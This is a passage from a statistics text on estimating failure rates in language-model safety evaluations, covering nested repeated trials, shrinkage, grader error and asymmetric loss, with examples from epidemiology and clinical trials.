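The methods described so far treat every trial as an independent draw from its category, but tests of language models often break that assumption. A model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers often run each prompt several times. The answers are then nested within prompts, the prompts within categories, and the categories within the evaluation. Some prompts are also paraphrases of one another, which adds a level between the prompt and the category. A hundred such trials can carry far less information than a hundred independent ones, so a formula that treats them as independent will shrink too little.

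### Five prompts or a hundred

Suppose that a category has N prompts and the tester collects R answers to each. Prompt i fails with its own probability pᵢ. Let B be the variance of these probabilities between prompts, and let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance between answers to one prompt. The variance of the category's observed rate is

(B + W/R) / N

Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the second part, while adding more prompts reduces both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls B the data variance and W the prediction variance.

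The two parts always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the category's true rate. With one answer per prompt, the formula is therefore the ordinary binomial variance. With more answers, the binomial formula gives a variance that is too small by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (R − 1)ρ, where ρ = B / (B + W)

The intraclass correlation ρ measures how similar answers to the same prompt are. It is 0 if all prompts fail equally often, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would give as much information.

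*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. On average, 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Across models, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. The table uses the median for a category with a true failure rate of 2.8%.

| Prompts | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error, percentage points | Effective sample size |
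|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 7.4 | 5 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 3.3 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.6 | 100 |

If J's five trials were five different prompts, running each 20 times would only reduce the standard error from 7.4 points to 6.4. Running a hundred different prompts once each, also 100 answers in total, would reduce it to 1.6.

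The value of 0.74 comes from coding tasks run at a low temperature, a setting that makes answers less random. Safety failures could be less consistent. If ρ were 0.3, 100 answers to five prompts would give about as much information as 15 independent trials. If ρ were 0.1, they would give about as much as 34.

#### The same five prompts or new ones

These standard errors are for estimates of the category's true rate, which covers all the prompts that could have been in the test. If the tester only wants to know how often the model fails on these five prompts, B drops out and the variance is W/(NR). With 20 answers to each prompt, the standard error is then 0.8 points. Treating the 100 answers as independent gives 1.6 points, which is twice the correct value for the five prompts and a quarter of the correct value for the category. Zhou and colleagues found the same two errors in their data,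 where the usual interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

It can be unclear whether a published failure rate is per prompt or per response. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. The model produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between four and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, and the rate per response would be between 0.24% and 1.2%.

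#### What this means for shrinkage

Shrinkage has to use the effective sample size, or a model with a separate effect for each prompt. Suppose J's one failing prompt fails all 20 times and the other four never fail. With a prior mean of 3% and a strength of 50, a tester who counts 20 failures in 100 independent trials gets an estimate of 14.3%. Using an effective sample size of 6.6 instead gives 5.0%, barely above the 4.5% from the original five trials. Kaur notes that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is an approximation.

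The tester also needs a value for ρ, and five prompts can't provide a good one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that standard errors adjusted for clustering are too small when there are few clusters. If all the prompts in a category come from one source, no analysis of that sample can show how much sources differ. A multilevel model can estimate a single B from all the categories together, assuming that prompts vary about as much in J as in the other categories.

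Repeating prompts is still worthwhile if new ones are expensive. If a prompt costs c and each answer costs a, then N prompts with R answers each cost N(c + Ra). Multiplying this by the variance gives (B + W/R)(c + Ra), which is smallest at

R = √(Wc / (Ba))

Using their median estimates of W and B, Zhou and colleagues find that five answers per prompt is best when a new prompt costs about as much as 88 answers. Even repeating each prompt without limit would have narrowed the median model's intervals by only 14%. Two or three runs are mainly useful for estimating W and B.

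### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, apply multilevel models to this kind of nested data. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and they also provide software for fitting the models. Their simplest model has one level of categories, which they call domains. For domain j, with yⱼ correct answers out of nⱼ,

yⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

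log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = dⱼ

dⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The average μ has a prior centred on zero, which corresponds to 50% accuracy. The spread between domains, σ, has a half-normal prior (the positive half of a normal distribution) with a scale of 0.1. Larger versions of the statistical model centre each subdomain's prior on its domain, and each domain's prior on the language model's own average.

In the first worked example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Pooling all the questions would give an overall accuracy of about 78%, because most were about reasoning. HiBayES instead puts the overall accuracy midway between the two domain accuracies, with an interval wide enough to include both.

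Another example comes from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0% or 100%. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than a binomial model.

Luettgau and colleagues say that multilevel models give stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points. Their examples don't test this for a small category, because the domains and subdomains had at least 257 questions each, and the ten attempts per GAIA task were part of a dataset of 11,650 observations. They also don't compare their estimates with known true rates. Stability is a weak requirement, since the pooled estimate is stable too.

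With little data, the estimates depend heavily on the priors. If a tester applied the priors of the first example to the ten categories in the running example, all ten estimates would be about 3%. When the average is 2.8%, a σ of 0.1 means that most true rates lie between about 2.5% and 3.1%, and 28 failures are too few to outweigh that assumption. The prior for the average would also raise the estimates slightly, because its most likely value is 50%. These priors did little harm in the first example, which had thousands of questions and accuracies near the middle of the scale. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before fitting a model. A tester who did so would see that the simulated failure rates were far too high and too similar across categories.

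### Prompts that resemble one another

Even with one answer per prompt, the trials may not be independent, because test authors often write many prompts from a few templates. The design effect has the same form as before, but R becomes the average size of a family of similar prompts. Kaur calculates that a correlation of only 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 with families of ten and 3.4 with families of 25.

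In some tests, the correlation is larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of 118 rules. The standard deviation of accuracy between rules averaged 22 points across 30 models, whereas chance alone would produce about 7. For a model that answers 75% of the questions correctly, that spread implies a correlation of about 0.24 and a design effect of nearly 12. The roughly 5,300 questions would then estimate the model's accuracy about as precisely as 460 independent ones.

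Similar prompts can also make categories look more different than they are. In the running example, the chi-squared statistic was 15.5, but it would average 9 if all the true rates were equal. A design effect of 1.7 in every category would raise that average to about 15. The apparent differences between categories, and the estimated prior strength of 115, could then come entirely from families of similar prompts.

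#### Finding the families automatically

A tester often has no list of which prompts belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer the groups from the text. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and group the prompts whose embeddings are closest. The number of groups is unknown, so the method averages over many possible numbers and gives more weight to those that fit the results well. It treats all prompts in a group as having the same success rate, and it averages the group rates, counting each group equally, to get the overall rate.

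The experiments tested two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, on four sets of attacks from Garak, a security-testing tool, and ran each set 25 times. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping the prompts reduced the mean absolute error in predicting held-out prompts by between 4% and 73%. On one set, the ordinary attack success rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia, but grouping changed them to 26% and 24%.

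The held-out test somewhat favours grouping. Llewellyn and colleagues used human labels to spread each family of prompts across the parts of the data, so the prompts used for fitting usually included some that closely resembled a given held-out prompt. The errors therefore measure how well the method predicts more prompts of the same kinds, and a new kind of attack could be harder to predict.

Counting groups equally also changes what the overall rate measures. If 16 of a category's 20 prompts are versions of one attack that always works, and the other four are unrelated attacks that never work, the ordinary failure rate is 80%, while the average over groups is about 20%. The group average better measures the share of attack types that succeed. If most real attackers use the attack that works, though, the ordinary rate is closer to the failure rate in use.

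Each group gets its own uniform prior, which adds two imaginary trials with one success. The groups don't share a learned prior, so this isn't shrinkage toward a common rate in the earlier sense. When rates are low, the uniform prior raises the estimates. On the set with the lowest success rate, Mamba's observed rate was 4%, but treating every prompt as its own group raised the estimate to 7%. With 25 runs, a prompt with no successes gets an estimate of 1/27, or 3.7%, so the prior alone can push the estimate above the rate a safety tester hopes to measure. A prior estimated from all the groups would avoid most of this problem.

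### When one beta distribution is not enough

The beta-binomial model can describe prompts within a category as well as categories within a test. A beta distribution has only two parameters, so its mean and variance determine its whole shape. Results from language models often cluster near 0% and 100%. A single beta can reproduce that pattern, because its density rises toward both ends when both parameters are below 1, but it fits a mixture of distinct kinds of prompts less well.

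Suppose that 90% of prompts never fail and the other 10% fail half the time. The mean failure rate is 5%, and the beta distribution with the same mean and variance has parameters of about 0.06 and 1.06. Under both distributions, 7.5% of prompts fail at least once in two attempts, but the results differ for more attempts. In 100 attempts, 10% of prompts would fail at least once, while the beta distribution predicts 24.5%. The beta distribution also predicts that about 1% of prompts will fail five times out of five, three times the correct figure. It can't put a separate group at 50%, so it spreads the failures over a continuous range of rates, including many very low ones and some near 100%.

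*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses a beta mixture, which is a weighted sum of beta distributions, to predict results over many attempts from only a few. The paper uses 80 recorded attempts per task for 104 combinations of a language model and a benchmark. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita fitted the mixture to five attempts per task, then predicted the chance that 60 attempts all succeed and the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over k from 1 to 60.

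The direct method puts each task's observed rate into the formula, and it can be badly wrong. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five attempts in a row. If it does, the direct method predicts that it will never fail, although it is almost certain to fail at least once in 60 attempts. The table shows each method's average error, measured against the results from all 80 attempts.

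| Tasks | Direct method | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics competitions, 30 tasks each | 12.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Five more mathematics competitions, 30 to 53 tasks each | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| 3,600 graduate-level questions | 13.7 points | 1.4 points |

Most of this gain came from estimating a shared distribution for all the tasks, as empirical Bayes does for categories, rather than from mixing distributions. A standard criterion that penalises extra parameters selected a single beta distribution in 95% of all fits, including every fit to five attempts at the graduate-level questions. With 35 or more attempts per question, though, 75% of fits to the graduate-level questions had at least two components.

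Five attempts per task are too few to reveal a complicated distribution of success rates. The distribution of counts out of m attempts depends only on the first m moments of the success rate p (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵐ). A mixture of H betas has 3H − 1 parameters, so five attempts can identify two components at most. With 30 tasks and five attempts at each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. A category with ten prompts would give even wider intervals, so a tester would have to fit the distribution to many categories at once.

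The method is also unnecessary for a plain failure rate, because the direct estimate is already unbiased for a single attempt. Tironi and colleagues recommend direct formulas whenever the tester has at least as many attempts per task as the prediction covers. The mixture is useful when the tester has fewer, for example five answers per prompt, and wants to know what a user would see after 60 attempts.

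### Tests with almost no failures

Safety tests of good models often produce zero failures in most categories. Suppose a new version of the system fails once in the 1,000 trials of the running example, in category F. The table shows how the estimates depend on the prior strength when the prior mean is 0.1%. The second column gives the probability of the observed counts relative to their probability with a strength of 100.

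| Prior strength | Relative probability of the counts | A (0 of 400) | F (1 of 40) | J (0 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.002% | 2.0% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.8% | 0.10% |
| Unlimited (no differences) | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.10% |

These strengths fit the data almost equally well, yet F's estimate varies by a factor of 20 across them and A's by a factor of about 40. One failure gives a little information about the average rate and almost none about how much the categories differ, so whether F looks dangerous depends on the strength the tester chooses.

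If no category has any failures, the counts are not enough to estimate even the average failure rate well. They become more probable as the prior mean falls toward zero, whatever the prior strength, so plug-in empirical Bayes estimates a rate of exactly 0% for every category, with no uncertainty. A full Bayesian model avoids this result only because the tester supplies a prior for the mean. For a given prior strength, halving the prior mean then halves the estimate for a category with no failures.

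*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this sensitivity fades as results come in. It predicts how AI systems will score on new benchmarks, using a prior strength of 2 and up to 31 observed outcomes. At 31 outcomes, the prior has only 6% of the weight, so moving its mean from 10% to 90% changes the estimate by 4.8 percentage points. That shift is small for an accuracy near 50%, but larger than most of the failure rates a safety tester wants to measure.

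A prior based on a lot of other data isn't automatically better. Ergun and colleagues fitted their prior means to 17.7 million public responses, but on their development data those means did slightly worse overall than a prior mean of 50% for every system. For rare failures, the new results can't correct a poor prior. Kaur shows that if a model passes 520 independent prompts, that result is 77% as probable with a failure rate of 0.1% as with a rate of 0.05%, so it barely favours the lower rate.

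### False alarms from the grader

The low rates in these tests also depend on whoever, or whatever, grades the answers. Most large tests use another language model as the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it detects, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it marks as failures. The measured failure rate averages

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

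The table assumes a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| True failure rate | Measured failure rate | Share of recorded failures that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 30% |

The false-positive rate sets a floor under the measured rate. With this grader, a model that never fails and one that fails once in 1,000 answers have almost the same measured rates. In the running example, category A's eight failures in 400 trials are exactly the number of false alarms expected from a system that never fails there. Solving the equation for the true rate lowers the overall estimate from 2.8% to 0.9%. If the false-positive rate were 3%, the estimate would be negative.

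Adding prompts doesn't lower this floor. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes variation between prompts, wordings and repeated answers, which averages out with more data, from the effect of the scoring method, which doesn't. Shrinkage doesn't lower the floor either, because the common rate it moves estimates toward includes the same false alarms. If the grader is oversensitive in some categories, a multilevel model treats the resulting false alarms as a real difference between categories.

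Asking the same grader several times helps less than it seems to, because a grader that misreads an answer once will often misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared a model that treats repeated judgements as independent with a beta-binomial model that allows for correlation. The independence model underestimated the grader's total error rate in all 42 settings, and on one of the two benchmarks its intervals were about 12 times narrower than those of the beta-binomial model.

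#### Correcting for the grader

To measure the grader's errors, a tester needs some human grades. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that statistical tests on raw grader scores can produce too many false positives even when the grader agrees closely with people. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is

corrected rate = grader's rate on all answers + (human rate − grader's rate) on the human-graded answers

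Suppose people grade a random 200 of the 1,000 answers in the running example. They find two failures, while the grader marked those two and four others. The correction is 1% − 3% = −2 percentage points, so the overall estimate falls from 2.8% to 0.8%. The correction alone has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is larger than the corrected rate. The size of the human-graded sample now limits the precision, even though the grader scored all 1,000 answers.

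In *LLM judges on trial*, the AI Security Institute instead recommends Bayesian regression models with a term for the grader, which estimate the grader's bias and the system's performance together. These models can account for known grader biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for answers from the same family of models. They need human grades, or other information about the correct answers, to distinguish a strict grader from a system that fails often.

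Correcting each category separately is much harder. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human-graded answers, and category I has only ten answers in total and category J only five. But a person can easily grade all fifteen, or check all 28 recorded failures in the test. Checking only the recorded failures removes false alarms but can't find failures that the grader missed, so the tester also needs to check a random sample of the passes.

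## When does shrinkage hide a category that is truly bad?

Shrinkage lowers the average error across categories but adds bias to the estimates for unusual ones, which are often what a safety tester is looking for. Suppose a category's true failure rate is 20% and its observed rate happens to match. The table shows its estimate under the earlier prior, which has a mean of 3% and a strength of 50. The last two columns give the root mean squared error, in percentage points, over repeated tests of the same category.

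| Failures / trials | Shrunken estimate | Error of shrunken estimate | Error of direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 5 | 4.5% | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| 4 / 20 | 7.9% | 12.4 | 8.9 |
| 10 / 50 | 11.5% | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| 40 / 200 | 16.6% | 4.1 | 2.8 |

After ten failures in 50 trials, the shrunken estimate is still little more than half the true rate. For this category, the direct estimate is more accurate than the shrunken one once there are at least eight trials.

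The problem comes from the prior, which gives a category about a 1 in 14,000 chance of a true failure rate above 20%. Bayes' rule therefore attributes much of a high observed rate to bad luck. If one category in 20 does fail that often, the prior is wrong, and the earlier argument that shrunken estimates need no correction for selection no longer applies.

Epidemiologists have the same worry about disease maps. *Spatial Epidemiology* shows a map of adult leukaemia in the English West Midlands on which smoothing removed all the extreme rates, many of them in rural areas. It warns that smoothing can also remove rates that are truly high, especially where few people live.

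Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004), in *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*, simulated cases of a disease in 532 Yorkshire wards to measure how much shrinkage hides a raised risk. One isolated ward would have had about five cases at normal risk. When its true risk was three times normal, the estimate averaged only 1.31 times normal. When its true risk was twice normal, the estimate averaged 1.05 times normal.

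The full posterior distribution was more informative than its mean. Richardson and colleagues flagged a ward if the posterior probability that its risk was above normal exceeded 80%. This rule caught almost all wards with three times the normal risk, even those with only five expected cases, and flagged fewer than 10% of ordinary wards. But at a failure rate of 2.8%, a tester would need about 180 trials to expect five failures, and J has only five trials.

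### The subgroup that looks worst and the one that is worst

*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit and harm of shrinkage in simulated clinical trials. Each trial had 1,000 patients in 25 overlapping subgroups. In one scenario, the drug had no effect in subgroup 4a, which held 30% of the patients, but worked in all the others.

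The simulation measures the drug's effect with a hazard ratio, which is the rate of bad outcomes on the drug divided by the rate on the comparison treatment. The true ratio was 1 in subgroup 4a and between 0.53 and 0.68 elsewhere. The biases in the table are differences between the natural logarithms of the estimated and true ratios. A bias of 0.29 means the estimated ratio is typically e^0.29, or 1.34, times the true one, so the drug looks less effective than it is. A negative bias makes it look more effective.

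| Method | Bias in 4a | Coverage in 4a | Bias in worst-looking subgroup | Coverage in worst-looking subgroup | How often 4a looked worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 0.00 | 95% | 0.29 | 81% | 51% |
| One characteristic at a time, weak shrinkage | −0.09 | 93% | 0.11 | 91% | 63% |
| One characteristic at a time, medium shrinkage | −0.14 | 89% | 0.03 | 92% | 65% |
| One characteristic at a time, strong shrinkage | −0.22 | 82% | −0.06 | 93% | 67% |
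| All subgroups together, strong shrinkage | −0.24 | 73% | −0.08 | 89% | 65% |

Coverage here is the share of simulated trials in which a nominal 95% interval contained the true effect. The two bias columns differ because they are for different subgroups. With direct estimates, an ordinary subgroup looked worst in nearly half of the trials, mostly by luck, and shrinkage removed most of the exaggeration in its estimate. Subgroup 4a really was different because the drug did not work there, so shrinkage toward the average made the drug appear to reduce the hazard by 9% to 21%.

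Shrinkage also made 4a easier to find. It would therefore have helped a tester decide which category to investigate, but it would have led one reporting the failure rate of a truly bad category to understate it. Subgroup 4a had about 300 patients, so its estimate moved much less than the estimate for a category with only a few trials would.

In a real trial, nobody knows the true effects. Wolbers and colleagues reanalysed a lymphoma trial in which one subgroup of low-risk patients had a direct hazard ratio of 1.17 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.19), which suggests harm. Their six shrunken estimates ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, all suggesting a benefit. The shrunken estimates may well be closer to the truth, but a reader who saw only those would not know that the direct estimate suggested harm. Wolbers and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of estimate.

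### Categories that differ for a known reason

Shrinking all categories toward one value assumes that they are exchangeable. This assumption fails if, for example, the developer knows that a model had no safety training in one of the tested languages. The simplest remedy is to add that knowledge as a predictor, as in the Fay-Herriot model, so that the estimate moves toward a rate typical of such languages. But if the predictor doesn't capture what makes a category bad, the estimate still moves toward the wrong value.

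Another remedy is to exempt a category from shrinkage. Wolbers and colleagues suggest this for subgroups where there is strong reason to expect a different effect, such as patients with a biomarker directly linked to the drug's target. The exempt category keeps its direct estimate, with all its noise. The tester also has to choose the category before seeing the results, because exempting whichever one came out worst would bring back the selection bias.

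#### When the least-tested categories are the riskiest

Exchangeability can also fail when a category's size is related to its risk. Rare topics may get few test cases, and developers may also have spent little effort making the system handle them safely. The overall rate then mostly describes the well-tested categories. In the running example, the six largest categories supply 94% of the trials behind the overall rate of 2.8%.

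Shrinkage does the most harm when rare categories have higher failure rates, because the smallest categories move furthest toward a prior mean that is too low for them. Suppose rare topics have a true failure rate of 10%, while the prior has a mean of 3% and the weight of 50 trials. The estimate for a rare topic will average 3.6% with five trials, compared with 9.2% with 400. Adding more small categories won't help, because their errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel.

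Shrinkage hid poor performance at small hospitals in Hospital Compare, a US programme that reports hospitals' death rates. Some of these hospitals treat only a few heart attacks a year, so the programme's model moved their estimated death rates close to the national average. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (2015) asks, "Is this a discovery or an assumption?" Studies have fairly consistently found higher death rates at hospitals that treat few patients, even after adjusting for how ill the patients were. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) concluded that the model understated how much worse these hospitals typically perform, and recommended adding the number of patients as a predictor.

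Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, examines the problem in data on economic mobility in US neighbourhoods. One measure is the chance that a Black child from a fairly poor family grows up to have a high income. Neighbourhoods with fewer such families have noisier estimates and, on average, higher mobility, so ordinary shrinkage moves their estimates toward a mean that is too low for them. For a few of the 15 measures Chen studied, choosing neighbourhoods by their shrunken estimates selected places with lower mobility than choosing by the raw estimates did.

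Chen's remedy, called CLOSE, lets the prior depend on the standard error σ of each estimate:

θ = m(σ) + s(σ) · Z

θ is the true value, and Z is random with mean zero and variance one. The analyst estimates the functions m and s from all the neighbourhoods, then shrinks each neighbourhood's direct estimate toward m(σ), the mean for neighbourhoods with similar precision. If Z is normal, the weight on the direct estimate is s(σ)²/(s(σ)² + σ²). In simulations based on the mobility data, CLOSE achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in mean squared error for every measure. Ordinary shrinkage achieved 70% on average and as little as 40% for some measures.

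A tester should let the prior depend on the number of trials instead of the estimated standard error. With pass-or-fail results, the estimated standard error depends on the observed failure rate, so the two are related even when the number of trials has no relation to the true failure rate.

The drawback is that the tester has to estimate how risk varies with size, and ten categories provide little evidence about that. G, H, I and J together had three failures in 60 trials, or 5%, compared with 2.7% for the six larger categories. If their prior mean were 5% instead of 3%, J's estimate would rise from 4.5% to 6.4% and H's from 5.0% to 6.4%. But if their true rate were also 2.7%, chance alone would produce three or more failures in 60 trials about 21% of the time. Since these data don't settle whether smaller categories are riskier, a tester could report both sets of estimates.

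### Priors that allow for exceptions

A tester who expects a few bad categories but doesn't know which they are can use a mixture prior. Suppose that 95% of categories come from the earlier prior and 5% come from a Beta(2, 8) distribution, which has a mean of 20%. One failure in five trials has a probability of 12.3% under the first distribution and 33.0% under the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that J is one of the bad categories is

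0.05 × 0.330 / (0.05 × 0.330 + 0.95 × 0.123) = 12%

J's estimated failure rate would be 4.5% if J were an ordinary category and 20% if J were a bad one. Weighting these by their probabilities gives about 6.5%. The probability that J's true rate is above 10% changes more, from about 5% under the single prior to about 15% under the mixture.

The mixture makes a larger difference when there is more evidence. The table uses the same matching results as before for a category with a true rate of 20%.

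| Failures / trials | Single prior | Mixture prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 5 | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| 4 / 20 | 7.9% | 12.9% |
| 10 / 50 | 11.5% | 17.8% |
| 40 / 200 | 16.6% | 19.8% |

The mixture makes estimates more sensitive to bad luck. A single failed trial again gives J the highest estimate, ahead of H at 5.6% and F at 5.2%. The tester also has to choose the share of bad categories. A share of 1% would put J at 5.0%, and a share of 10% at 8.1%. Ten categories are too few to determine which share is right.

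Richardson and colleagues found a similar pattern with a mixture model for the Yorkshire wards. When a ward's true risk was three times normal, the model estimated it at more than 2.5 times normal once the ward had about ten expected cases. With less information, the model tended to treat raised-risk wards as ordinary and smoothed them more than the standard model did.

#### Heavy-tailed priors

A heavy-tailed prior allows for exceptions without a separate group of bad categories. It gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does. Tweedie's formula shows why this matters. It corrects an estimate y by σ² times the slope of the log density of all the estimates, and the slope far from the mean m depends on the prior:

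- With a normal prior of variance τ², the correction is −σ²(y − m)/(τ² + σ²), which grows without limit as y moves away from m.
- With a double-exponential prior, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of its centre, the correction levels off at a constant.
- With a Cauchy prior, which has even heavier tails, the correction for large y is about −2σ²/(y − m), so it shrinks toward zero.

Pericchi and Pérez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, tested these priors on the 1970 baseball data. They call the poor estimate for Roberto Clemente "the Clemente problem". His estimate was .290 with a normal prior, .304 with a double-exponential prior and .314 with a Cauchy prior, when the priors were matched in centre and spread. His later average was .346, so the Cauchy estimate was the closest. The Cauchy prior also lowered the mean squared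 error across all 18 players by 5%.

The Cauchy prior did not improve the estimate for every extreme player. Thurman Munson's estimate was .245 with the normal prior and .238 with the Cauchy prior, slightly further from his later average of .316. The normal priors also scored slightly better on two standard model-comparison criteria, so a tester who relied on those criteria might not have chosen a heavy-tailed prior. These results come from a single small dataset.

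Other evidence suggests the benefit of heavy-tailed priors is modest. Richardson and colleagues found no notable difference between normal and double-exponential priors in their disease maps. In the clinical simulation, a heavy-tailed prior identified subgroup 4a in 65% of simulated trials, compared with 62% for a normal prior in the same kind of model. Heavy tails matter most when a category's own results clearly conflict with the prior, which rarely happens when the category has only five trials.

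### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris proposed a more direct fix in the early 1970s. Their limited-translation rule uses the shrunken estimate unless it differs from the direct estimate by more than a set number of standard errors. If it does, the rule moves the direct estimate toward the shrunken one by only that number of standard errors.

For the baseball data, Efron and Morris considered limiting each player's shrinkage to 0.68 standard errors. This limit lowers the largest possible expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the direct estimate, while keeping 80% of the total error reduction from shrinkage. Clemente's estimate rises from .290 to .351, very close to his later average. Munson's falls from .244 to .218, which increases his error from 1.08 to 1.49 standard errors. The total squared error rises from 5.0 to 5.8, a third of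 the direct estimates' total. A looser limit reduces the total to 4.5 and gives Clemente .334.

The rule protects against a large error in one category, which the James-Stein guarantee does not. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) adds that values far from the rest reduce the total gain from James-Stein shrinkage. An extreme value increases the spread of the estimates, so James-Stein shrinks all of them less, including those that would benefit from more shrinkage.

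Limited translation can bring back most of the noise in very small categories. If a tester applied the limit of 0.68 standard errors to the running example, using the standard errors for a 2.8% rate, J's estimate could move only five points, from 20% to 15%. F's estimate would be 5.7% and H's would be 7.5%. J's observed rate is 2.3 standard errors above 2.8%, but one failure in five trials could easily happen by chance if the true rate were 2.8%.

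#### Dynamic borrowing

Limited translation reduces the influence of the other categories on one category's estimate when that category differs too much from them. Statisticians call such methods dynamic borrowing, and many come from clinical trials that reuse data from earlier patients. *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) includes limited translation among these methods and compares it to a hypothesis test, because the correction depends on whether the difference passes a threshold.

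*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) applies the idea to school test scores. The main US assessment doesn't report a group's average in a state if fewer than 62 students from that group took the test there. A standard survey model uses the same regression coefficients in every state and lets only the overall level vary. Yavuz and Kaplan's model lets every coefficient vary between states and gives each its own between-state variance. It therefore shares more information between states about effects that are similar everywhere and less about effects that vary.

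A simulation compared the standard model with dynamic borrowing, using student scores with a standard deviation of 40 points. In ten states that differed widely from the national pattern, the standard model's 95% intervals contained the true group average only 50% of the time, compared with 93% for dynamic borrowing. For Asian students in Alaska, with a sample of about 26, the standard model's intervals contained the true average only 2% of the time, and its average error was 18.6 points. Dynamic borrowing raised the coverage to 95% and cut the error to 6.8 points.

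Very small groups paid for this flexibility. The table gives the average absolute error in the same ten states.

| Students in group | Standard model | Dynamic borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 8.5 points | 22.3 points |
| 4 to 10 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| 11 to 30 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| More than 30 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

The simulation set the smallest groups' true averages close to the national ones, which favours the standard model in those groups. The standard model would have done worse if those averages had been far from the national ones. But dynamic borrowing was still not clearly more precise than direct estimates. It avoided overconfident estimates mostly by borrowing less, so an estimate for a category like J would rest on little more than its own five trials.

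### When understating a risk is the worse mistake

All the estimates so far are meant to keep squared error small, which penalizes an estimate five points too low as much as one five points too high. In a safety test, an estimate that is too low may lead a developer to release a dangerous system, while one that is too high may only lead to extra testing. *Empirical Bayes estimators for the reproduction parameter of Borel-Tanner distribution* makes the same objection to squared error in infectious disease surveillance.

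It uses an asymmetric alternative called LINEX loss. If d is the estimate minus the true rate, the version that penalises underestimates more heavily is

loss = e^(−cd) + cd − 1, with c > 0

The loss grows exponentially when the estimate is too low and almost linearly when it is too high. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) gives the estimate with the smallest expected loss, which in this notation is

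(1/c) · log E[e^(cp) | data]

where p is the category's true rate. If the posterior is normal, this equals the posterior mean plus c/2 times the posterior variance. The estimate therefore rises most for the categories the tester knows least about. With c = 50, understating a rate by five points costs about 5.5 times as much as overstating it by five. Under the single prior with a mean of 3% and a strength of 50, the estimates become:

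| Category | Failures / trials | Squared error | LINEX loss, c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 400 | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| F | 3 / 40 | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| I | 0 / 10 | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| J | 1 / 5 | 4.5% | 8.6% |

The tester has to choose c, and statisticians have no agreed method. Some ask experts, and others try a range of values. The resulting estimate is deliberately too high on average, so a report should not present it as a best guess or use it to calculate an overall failure rate.

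A tester can also keep squared error but give more weight to errors in categories with high true rates. If the weight is w(p), the best estimate is

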